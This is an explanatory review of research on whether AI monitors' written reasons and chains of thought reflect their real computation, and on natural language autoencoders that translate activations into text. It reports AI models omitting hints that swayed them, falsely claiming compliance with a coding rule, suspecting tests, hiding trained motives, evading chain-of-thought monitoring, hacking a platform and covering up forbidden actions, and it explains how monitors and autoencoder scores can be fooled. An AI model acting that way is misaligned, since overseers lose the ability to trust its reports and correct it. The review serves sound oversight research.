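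Manipulation can also enter through the audit data or the auditors. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies companies that adjust the data they submit until it looks fair, and how well statistical tests can detect the change. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) studies audits of a language model in which several auditors pool their results. One dishonest auditor can make the model appear fair, and each false report looks like an honest one from an auditor who asked unusual questions. But the dishonest auditor has to adjust its reports every round to keep cancelling out the honest results, so they stop resembling its earlier ones. The proposed defence checks for that inconsistency and gives such reports less weight.

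## Reasons that language-model monitors write for their verdicts

A monitor built on a language model can write its own reasons, so it needs no separate explainer. Suppose the bank gives such a model its instructions, the details of the €9,400 payment and the customer's attached message, and asks for a verdict and a short justification. The model writes both in one reply, one word or word fragment at a time, and each word or fragment depends on the instructions, the case and what the model has already written. Nothing in this process guarantees that the justification describes the computation behind the verdict.

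### Reasons before and after the verdict

If a monitor writes "flag" before it writes its reason, the reason can't have influenced the verdict. The reason may still be accurate, but the monitor could equally well have written whatever usually justifies a flag. If the reason comes first, the monitor processes it while choosing the verdict, so the reason can influence the verdict. It may not, though, because the monitor may already be likely to choose "flag" and write an argument to support it.

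Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before answering. When a reasoning model serves as a monitor, it writes these working notes, called a chain of thought, before giving its verdict. It often adds a short reason for the reviewer, who may never see the notes.

Asking an AI judge for reasons before its verdict affects the verdict. The judges in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) normally explained themselves in detail before comparing two answers. When the researchers told them to give only a verdict, their judgments became less consistent in many of the tests.

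Individual sentences of a model's written reasoning may have much less effect on its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by removing one sentence of reasoning at a time and checking whether the answer changed. In general-purpose models, it changed less than 18 per cent of the time. Models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning depended more on their written steps. But the tasks were simple (judging whether a text is positive or negative, and school mathematics), and removing a sentence can leave the answer unchanged because the other sentences already imply what it said.

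*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) compared three ways of asking for reasons. Five small models judged pairs of summaries that said the same thing in different words, with labels that attributed one to a language model and the other to an older program. Some judges gave a verdict with a brief explanation, and some did the same but also had to consider four criteria. Others had to write notes quoting the evidence, then base their scores only on those notes, which they could not change. When the researchers swapped the labels and later revealed the true ones, the first two groups changed their verdicts in 76 to 85 per cent of cases, and the third in 5 to 22 per cent.

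When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, judges using the criteria echoed the padding in their explanations more often than judges without them. This is a poor test of whether reasoning before the verdict helps, because the published prompt for the criteria still asks for the verdict before the explanation. Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed drastically even when the verdict stayed the same. The average distance they report between explanations, 0.75 to 0.81, is hard to believe, because two unrelated texts would score about 0.5 on the scale they define.

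### The hint test

The standard test of whether a model's written reasons are faithful is to add a hint that changes its answer and check whether the reasons mention the hint. Suppose the payments monitor clears a transfer, but flags it once the case file includes the line "a senior analyst finds this suspicious". If the monitor gives only speed and a new payee as its reasons, it has left out the line that changed its verdict.

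Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they planted biases in prompts, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority or by making the answers to worked examples follow a positional pattern. The biases changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention them.

Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often two reasoning models acknowledged hints that changed their answers. It added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than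 those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation is not evidence of a faithful one. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each kind of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted an answer as influenced if it changed to the one in the hint, and calculated

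faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

The overall rate was 69.7 per cent, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference. The results depended heavily on the kind of hint and on which grader was used to assess the reasoning. One grader was the model Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was a program that searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to three other models.

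| Hint | Answers influenced | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

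The graders disagreed most about the expert's opinion, probably because the program accepted any mention of the expert, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the opinion. A monitor that wrote "an analyst was suspicious, but I have judged the case independently" could pass the program's check and fail Claude's. The lowest rate may also be partly an artefact, because the supposed earlier answer was counted as influencing only 11 per cent of the replies, and some of those might have changed without it, leaving nothing to acknowledge.

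The rates for DeepSeek-R1 vary so much between studies that the absolute numbers mean little. It acknowledged hints 39 per cent of the time in Anthropic's study and 74.8 per cent in Young's, which used more explicit hints and a looser standard. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured 59 per cent. Comparisons within one study are more reliable. In Chua and Evans's study, DeepSeek's non-reasoning model described the hint's influence only 7 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for R1.

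Researchers disagree about whether hint tests still work on recent models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests lose their value as models improve, because the models stop falling for the hints. They quote Anthropic's admission in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable test dedicated to faithful reasoning. A post on the forum LessWrong, responding to such statements by Anthropic, contends that hint tests still mostly work. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what the leading developers had published up to October 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both report tests of faithfulness, but their different measures make the results hard to compare. Anthropic's reports still showed some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra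 seemed less faithful than an earlier model in some scenarios.

The reason a reviewer sees may reveal less than the model's working notes. Using a rough keyword search, Young found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the notes but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young calls this systematic suppression, but the prompt only told the models to select an answer, so a short reply didn't need to mention the hint. Still, a bank that keeps only the final reason would lose most of the acknowledgments.

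### Hints given to AI judges

*Lie to Me* tested models that answer exam questions, while *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a role closer to a monitor's. Six somewhat older models wrote which of two texts was better, then gave a reason. The researchers attached invented labels to the texts, such as "written recently (in 2025)" or "written a long time ago (in 1950)", then swapped the labels and measured how much the choices shifted.

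On 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer was labeled as recent than when it was labeled as old. On 100 pairs of creative texts, the shift for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points. Neither model mentioned the dates in its reasons. Where a label hardly shifted the choices, the lack of mentions proves little, because Marioriyad and colleagues calculated the share of mentions over all cases, including those in which the label made no difference.

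Reasons can also cite something that made little difference to the verdict. In the factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46 per cent of its reasons, although swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. A reviewer who searched the reasons for signs of discrimination would have suspected Qwen of using ethnicity and missed GPT-4o's preference for recent texts.

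*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary test questions that contain no hints. A model may give the same answer to two contradictory questions and justify it with a different argument each time. For example, a payments monitor might agree that customer A is riskier than customer B, then agree that B is riskier than A when asked the reverse.

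*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) contends that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint it was given. For example, the hint might prompt the model to re-examine the evidence and then report its new conclusions honestly. Davies and Bearman point out that hint tests can also miss two problems. Writing may help the model compute an answer even if the words don't describe that computation, or the choice of words may carry hidden information. They recommend a separate test for each problem, and found that no leading developer publishes a full set.

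### Text from an interested party

Unlike an attribution method, which treats the customer's message as input to a calculation, a language-model monitor reads it as language, and the launderer may have written it. The same model decides the verdict and writes the reason, so the launderer's account can influence both. The reviewer may then mistake that account for the monitor's own finding. The image attacks needed the network's weights or its explanations, but anyone who can submit text to a language-model monitor has some influence over its output.

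Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, measured how easily a false statement can sway AI judges that can check the evidence themselves, for instance by running code or querying a database. They told each judge that an expert had reviewed the work and reached a particular conclusion, which was the opposite of the judge's earlier verdict. This overturned up to 40 per cent of the judges' correct verdicts. Placing the statement in the record under review, which is closer to the launderer's position, had about half the effect of placing it in the judge's instructions.

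In 67 to 75 per cent of the harmful reversals by two Claude models acting as judges, the model investigated, stated the right conclusion, and then gave the expert's verdict anyway. A reviewer could notice that contradiction by reading the whole reply. Smaller models more often invented evidence for the new verdict or stopped investigating early, which a reviewer could detect only by checking the evidence.

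Warning one judge not to trust earlier reviews reduced the harmful reversals from 18 to 5 per cent. But it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the statement corrected, from 30 to 12 per cent. Brown and colleagues consider these results optimistic because they knew what kind of statement to warn against.

### Reasons that please a grader

Training can make reasons misleading even if nobody intends it. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores replies much as a human reader would. The reward model receives the reply but not the computation behind it, so it can't distinguish a faithful reason from a convincing invention. Training therefore favours reasons that read well over honest ones that sound bad.

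Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, showed this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. They gave it mathematics problems with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solution. For each problem, the model wrote 16 replies and a reward model picked the best. Doing this instead of taking a single reply raised accuracy from 75.2 to 93.6 per cent, but lowered the share of replies in which the model admitted using the book from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent.

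Most of that gain probably didn't come from cheating, because accuracy also rose when the book didn't contain the solution. Having the solution in the book raised accuracy by 18.8 percentage points before the selection and 15.0 after it. The model therefore still relied heavily on the book, though no more than before, and its explanations hardly ever disclosed this.

The problem was clearer in a second experiment, in which the model had to choose "his" or "her" for a person in a sentence and was told not to rely on stereotypes about occupations. Naming an occupation instead of using a neutral word such as "person" raised the share of stereotypical answers by 7.6 percentage points before the reward model's selection and by 20.9 points afterwards. Acknowledgments increased too, but only from 23.3 to 30.3 per cent. When Ferreira and colleagues used the reward model's preferences to train the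 model, the influence of the forbidden information grew in seven of eight comparisons, and acknowledgments did not increase correspondingly.

Anthropic's 2025 study found the same pattern in reinforcement learning. According to Young's summary, models learned to exploit hints for reward but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. Penalising particular content in the working notes can also backfire. Davies and Bearman warn that a model may learn to leave its bad intentions out of the notes without changing its behaviour.

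A better grader might help, but only if it is asked the right question. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three AI judges rated explanations of why a system had denied a request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they said yes to nearly all of them and barely distinguished faithful from unfaithful explanations. They scored 0.54 to 0.56 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. Two of the judges scored 0.97 and 0.92 when asked instead whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved, but the third scored only 0.67.

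Ferreira and colleagues instead told the reward model whether the answer changed when they removed the forbidden information. This made misleading explanations less common in their experiments. A bank could give its grader similar information by rerunning the payments monitor without the customer's country of birth, but the bank would have to know in advance which information to remove.

### Evidence that written reasons are informative

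Hint tests look for failures, so they say little about how useful reasons are in ordinary cases. Mayne and colleagues measured this by asking whether a model's explanation helps someone predict its other decisions. They showed five other models, the predictors, a decision and asked them to predict the decision in a similar real case, first without the explanation and then with it. Their measure is

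gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises the predictors' accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent corrects 9 of every 30 errors, a gain of 0.30. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly about health, business and ethics, the gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Explanations by other models that had made the same decision helped the predictors less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that the models have some information about their own decision-making that an outsider lacks.

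However, 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Misleading explanations didn't generally involve protected characteristics, and in the income data, changes to sex or race made them no more likely. But these models had no particular reason to hide anything, and an explanation can help predict most of a monitor's decisions without revealing a rule that affects only a few customers.

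Written reasoning should also be more informative when a task is too hard to do without it, because a model that has to work through many steps in writing can't easily leave out the important ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) criticises tests of faithfulness for not separating a model's need to reason in writing from its tendency to do so, and for relying mostly on simple questions. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) tested several leading models on challenging tasks. The models did well on both measures, which were whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. The researchers caution that these results describe normal behaviour and don't replace tests of models that try to evade monitoring.

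Written reasoning can also be useful for oversight without being completely faithful. Most of the evidence concerns the reasoning of the AI systems being monitored rather than the reasons monitors give, but both are text that a language model writes about its own task. In one study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Anthropic judged that the written reasoning of its model Opus 4.8 was a good reflection of what the model went on to do. After its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI estimated that monitoring their chains of thought would probably have caught the activity if the monitoring system had been running.

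The argument from hard tasks weakens as models improve. Davies and Bearman report that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can do far more than its predecessors without any written reasoning, and that OpenAI found its chain of thought substantially harder to monitor. OpenAI's safety overview says the model could evade such monitoring, mainly when told to, but that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Deciding whether to flag a €9,400 payment probably needs little reasoning from a current model, so the bank can't assume that its monitor needs its written reasons to reach a verdict.

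## Translating a model's internal activity into text

If a monitor can reach a verdict without writing out its reasoning, a reviewer might learn more from its activations than from the reasons it gives. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as a motive for Anthropic's work on monitoring methods that read activations directly. Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

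The best-known tool for translating activations into text is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. It seemed to avoid several weaknesses of self-reported reasons:

- A separate model writes the translation, and its training rewards it for capturing the activation, not for pleasing a reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it may therefore report honestly even when the model under study would not.
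- The translating model sees one activation instead of the whole case. A monitor that is asked whether country of birth influenced its verdict can reread the file and work out an acceptable answer. The translating model has much less material for that.
- Nobody asks the translating model a question, so it has no cue about which answer to give. An unprompted mention of country of birth is better evidence than a "yes" to a direct question.
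- A program can score each translation without human judges, by testing how well another model can rebuild the activation from the text.

Later research has cast most doubt on the score.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

The method uses three copies of one language model. The target model is the one being studied, and it doesn't change. The verbaliser describes the target model's activations in text, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activations from those descriptions. Suppose the bank's payments monitor is a language model, and the bank wants to know what the monitor represents internally just before it writes "flag".

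1. The bank runs the €9,400 case through the monitor and records the activation h at that point, from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. A program scales h to length one.
2. The program inserts h into a fixed prompt that asks for a description, in the place where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbaliser writes a description z, made up of four or five short passages.
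3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.

Before the bank can use the NLA, the verbaliser and reconstructor have to practise on activations from a large collection of text. Their joint objective is to minimise the rebuilding error:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write descriptions like those with the smallest reconstruction error. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from whatever the verbaliser writes.

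Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error of a program that ignores the description and always guesses the average. If that program's error is 0.50 and the NLA's is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The FVE is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0 if it is no better than guessing the average.

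In some early experiments, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers start training with summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. These summaries are guesses, based on the text that led to each activation, at what a language model would be thinking about at that point. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to their style. The FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

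### What the descriptions revealed in audits

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model began writing in it, as if the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the auditors to faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

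In another case, the auditors rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. A separate method that traces influences through the network supported this account.

NLAs can also reveal what a model leaves out of its written output. Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a programming task without macros, but it used one and added a line to the program stating that it had not. The NLA descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model never mentioned in its own text.

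Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions suggested Claude suspected it was being tested in 16 per cent of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although the model never wrote down such a suspicion. The figure was 26 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1 per cent for ordinary conversations. The researchers can't observe what the model believed, so they checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they pushed the activations towards "this is a test", and it fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic. The percentages are somewhat arbitrary, because a transcript counted if any of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned a test.

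In a harder trial, an AI investigator examined a model that researchers had trained to please reward models while hiding this motive. The model had dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and the investigator had to find the motive behind them. With an NLA but no access to the training data, the investigator found it 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for investigators with other interpretability tools.

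Some evidence also suggests that the descriptions correspond to activity that affects behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activation included this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to fit the new description, though some of the new lines were odd.

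NLAs can reveal information that a model has but can't report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge when a book was written, how old a blogger was, and what an essay writer's native language was. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. A payments monitor might infer a customer's native language from the message attached to a transfer, and an NLA could reveal that inference even if the monitor denied making it.

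### False claims in the descriptions

The descriptions also contain many false statements. In the rhyme example, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the claims against the text. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64 per cent of claims about themes were true, compared with 28 per cent of those about named people or things and 24 per cent of those about details. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA got the subject right but named a chronicle that the text doesn't mention.

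They therefore advise reading descriptions for their themes, and giving weight to a specific claim only if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring activations. In their tests, recurring claims were more likely to be true. But recurrence probably does little to guard against systematic errors, because the verbaliser may repeat the same mistake. They also found that deleting true claims from a description increased the rebuilding error more than deleting false ones did, but the effect was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true.

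A reviewer at the bank can check statements about the payment, such as its size or the payee's location, against the case file. But the most important statement might be about the monitor's reasoning, such as "the customer's birthplace makes this suspicious", and nothing in the file would confirm or refute it. The accuracy figures above don't cover such statements.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found even more errors in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it. For example, one text gives the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an NLA in the study offered three other names in a single sentence, none of them close. The figures may overstate the problem, because a correct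 claim about the model's own reasoning would presumably also count as unsupported.

Yet the descriptions were informative. A language model given only a description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. A description can evidently convey the gist of a text even when most of its details are wrong.

More training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as the FVE rose.

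### High scores for false descriptions

In July 2026, researchers tested how much the score depends on truth. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. One started training on ordinary summaries by Claude, while for the other they told Claude to make every statement in the summaries false. For example, Claude described a text about a Latin American textile craft as tracing the craft to Portuguese fishing villages.

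After training, the normal NLA had an FVE of 0.70 and the second had 0.68, so a buyer would have almost no way to tell them apart by their scores. But 99.3 per cent of the second NLA's claims were "implausible", which in this study meant false about the text. Few of the normal NLA's claims were true either, and the share fell from 21 per cent before reinforcement learning to 7.6 per cent after it. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more accurate claims with a lower FVE of 0.61, although comparisons between different target models are rough.

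The researchers suggest two reasons why false descriptions could score so well. First, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to write falsehoods, and that word seems to matter a great deal. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which deals with the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false statements tended to stay close to the text's topic, so the reconstructor could learn which falsehoods go with which texts.

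Training did remove statements that were merely useless. The researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, and it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps, probably because it took up space without helping to rebuild the model's internal activity. A supplier therefore couldn't easily plant the same reassuring sentence in every description. But a supplier that provided both the monitor and its NLA might be able to begin the NLA's training with misleading summaries and still show the bank a normal score. The experiment used only one small model and a small training set, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to larger ones.

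Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined the score claim by claim, using the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto's score, r, measures how closely the directions of the original and rebuilt activations match, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. A program altered one specific claim at a time, leaving the rest of the description as it was, and calculated

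drop = r(original description) − r(description with one claim altered)

If the drop was greater than 0.05, the score depended on that claim. The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1 per cent of 1,517 specific claims passed this test. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 raised the share to 4.2 per cent.

About 2 per cent is a lower bound because the test misses many claims that matter. In a control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that descriptions repeat information. If a description mentions a foreign payee three times, altering one mention leaves the reconstructor with the other two. If the test missed specific claims at the same rate as in the control, the true share would be about 7.5 per cent, still a small minority.

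Dingeto's other tests suggest that the score reflects a description's general meaning. Paraphrasing a description preserved 89 per cent of the score, while masking its content words left only 4 per cent. Most specific facts could not be recovered from the activation, so the verbaliser was presumably guessing when it stated them.

### Private codes

A false word can also raise the score if the verbaliser and reconstructor have learned to use it as a signal. Dingeto showed this with short invented stories, each built from a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, so the facts were always known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, but the verbaliser placed her "at the market carrying a mirror". That description scored 0.94. Replacing "market" lowered the score by 0.10 and replacing "mirror" lowered it by 0.11, so the reconstructor was relying on both false words.

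Such codes developed in all five runs of the standard training. To confirm that they were private to each pair of models, Dingeto had a separately trained reconstructor read the descriptions. The share of statements in the coded positions that affected the score fell from 53 to 89 per cent with the original reconstructor to between 8 and 23 per cent with the new one, while true statements kept their influence. A bank that could train its own reconstructor could use the same test on a supplier's NLA.

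Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, found little sign of hidden coding in Anthropic's NLAs. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. The two findings are compatible because the tests detect different kinds of code. Paraphrasing disrupts a code that depends on the exact choice or order of words. But if the code is a false statement, such as that Mia is at a market, the French translation still contains it, and a reconstructor that understands French can still use it. Anthropic's test therefore doesn't rule out the kind of code that Dingeto found.

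Dingeto's setting is also very artificial, with stories in a tiny vocabulary and small models trained from scratch, so codes may form more easily there than in a large NLA. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably produce hidden coding.

### Checking a description with a probe

A probe is a simple formula fitted to activations to detect one thing, such as whether a certain word appeared in the text. It takes the activation directly as input, so rewriting the description can't change its output. Dingeto tested whether a probe could catch lies that the rebuilding score missed.

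The test used Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. Dingeto gave one copy extra training, called RECAP, which required that simple predictors could identify from its activations which of 64 chosen words had recently appeared. This keeps the information in a form that a probe can read and barely reduces the model's performance. A control copy had only ordinary training.

An adversary then took honest descriptions and replaced a true word with one of the chosen words that had not appeared, picking whichever substitute gave the highest score. For the RECAP copy, a random false word lowered the score by 0.173, while the best substitute lowered it by only 0.022. The adversary therefore escaped

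1 − 0.022 / 0.173 ≈ 87 per cent

of the penalty for lying.

Dingeto measured the probe's performance by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the probe scores a random true claim above a random false one. Suppose a probe gives two true claims scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two false claims 0.7 and 0.2. The true claim scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

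Against the adversary's best lies, the probe had an AUC of 0.95 on the RECAP copy but only 0.51 on the control copy. Reading the activation directly is therefore not enough, because the control copy's activations didn't contain the information in a form the probe could reliably use. When the adversary also knew the probe and chose the lies the probe was most likely to miss, the AUC fell to 0.91 on the RECAP copy and 0.24 on the control copy.

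These results come from a model more than 40 times smaller than Qwen2.5-7B, and the honest descriptions scored only about 0.3. The adversary could change the text but not the activations. RECAP also gave no advantage for words outside the chosen list. Most of its effect disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the extra predictors, so a supplier would have to continue the special training through every update.

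The bank could ask its supplier to make country of birth one of the protected items. If a description then included a false claim that the monitor's activation didn't contain this item, a probe could expose the error. But the activation might contain the customer's country of birth only because it is in the case file. Dingeto acknowledges that a model can store information without using it, so the probe couldn't establish that the monitor flagged the payment because of the customer's country of birth.

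### Identifying an activation without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes a more general objection to the rebuilding score. Suppose an activation is described as responding to words like "sorry" and as being the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to locate the activation. The second part is about what the activation does. If someone replaced it with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words shifted the reconstructor's estimate of the activation. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a police line-up, where a witness may describe a suspect well enough to pick them out without knowing what they did.

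They also criticise Anthropic's advice to treat descriptions as hypotheses and confirm them by other means. Such confirmation is possible for ordinary faults like the language switching, where the auditors could search the training data. It is much harder for hidden motives or a suspicion of being tested, where NLAs are most needed. Anthropic's experiments on test awareness show that activations differ between tests and ordinary use, but the difference could reflect either a belief about being tested or a reaction to artificial-looking prompts.

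Šekrst and Geld don't think the rhyme experiment answers the objection, even though changing the description changed the model's behaviour. They argue that the behaviour, rather than the score, confirmed the description, and that the score would have been just as high for a misleading word that picked out the same activation. This is a convincing criticism of the score, but researchers can still test claims about hidden reasoning by creating cases in which they know the cause of a model's behaviour and counting how often an NLA reports it correctly. The trial with the hidden motive was one such case, though success on a planted motive may not carry over to one that arises naturally.

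Bazzani and Mossing created another such case with a variant of the hint test. They put a misleading mark beside a wrong answer, removed it to find out whether it had caused Qwen3-8B's mistake, and checked whether the NLA's description revealed the mark's influence. Performance on this test improved early in training, but after that neither further training nor a better NLA raised it. They also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. These results support Šekrst and Geld's suspicion that the descriptions are more informative about what an activation contains than about what it does.

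Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for using the descriptions as evidence. First, researchers should test a sample of the claims about what activations do by altering the activations and observing the model. Second, they should report those claims separately from claims that only identify an activation. Third, they should publish the error rate for checkable claims, treat it as the minimum error rate for uncheckable ones, and demand stronger tests when a mistake would have serious consequences.

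### Attempts to make the descriptions more accurate

In September 2026, Lek and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training objective, which rewards only information that improves the reconstructor's single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and the description correctly narrows this to east or west. East and west average to zero, as do all four directions, so the best guess does not improve and the description receives no reward.

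Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise with the help of the description. For example, if the noisy copy lies between north and east, a description that narrows the answer to east or west lets the reconstructor choose east, so the description earns a reward. The table shows the share of claims that the source text contradicted or didn't support.

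| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Standard training, repeated by Lek and colleagues | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The Flow-NLA descriptions were about as informative as the others and had fewer writing faults, but the text did not support most of their claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new objective can also reward unsupported wording.

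Bazzani and Mossing tried a more direct remedy in November 2026. They let the verbaliser read activations from many layers and a summary of the activations at earlier positions. For the last 50 training steps, they also had a language model reward claims it could verify and penalise claims it could refute. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate. The only clear loss was that the NLA became worse at detecting concepts the researchers had added to the activations. When they used the language model to judge claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

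The judge can correct only claims that it can check. If training removes the visible errors but not the errors about a model's reasoning, the descriptions become more convincing to a reviewer without becoming more faithful. Šekrst and Geld propose using the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum estimate of the error rate for the rest, but that would then no longer be safe. Bazzani and Mossing did not test for this directly, but the lack of improvement on their hint test is consistent with it.

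They also found that descriptions can become less useful as the score improves. As training went on, the descriptions became less likely to reveal the historical period of a text or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though the rebuilding error kept falling. A supplier who chose the highest-scoring version of an NLA could therefore end up with one that is worse for auditing.

### Monitoring and investigation

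The computation NLAs require limits what they can monitor. Each description takes about 500 tokens (words or word fragments), and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every activation in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. Describing only a sample of activations can miss brief signals. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested more often than descriptions of 50 sampled activations suggested. Averaging neighbouring activations reduces the computation needed to cover a long transcript, but Bazzani and Mossing found that it also dilutes signals that appear at only a few points.

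These limits matter less in an investigation after an incident, because investigators can choose a few moments to examine closely. In December 2026, Lindsey reported a growing need for such investigations, because Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. In the payments example, a description that mentions the customer's country of birth would be a good reason to investigate the monitor, but the lack of a mention would be a poor reason to stop investigating.

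## How reviewers respond to misleading explanations

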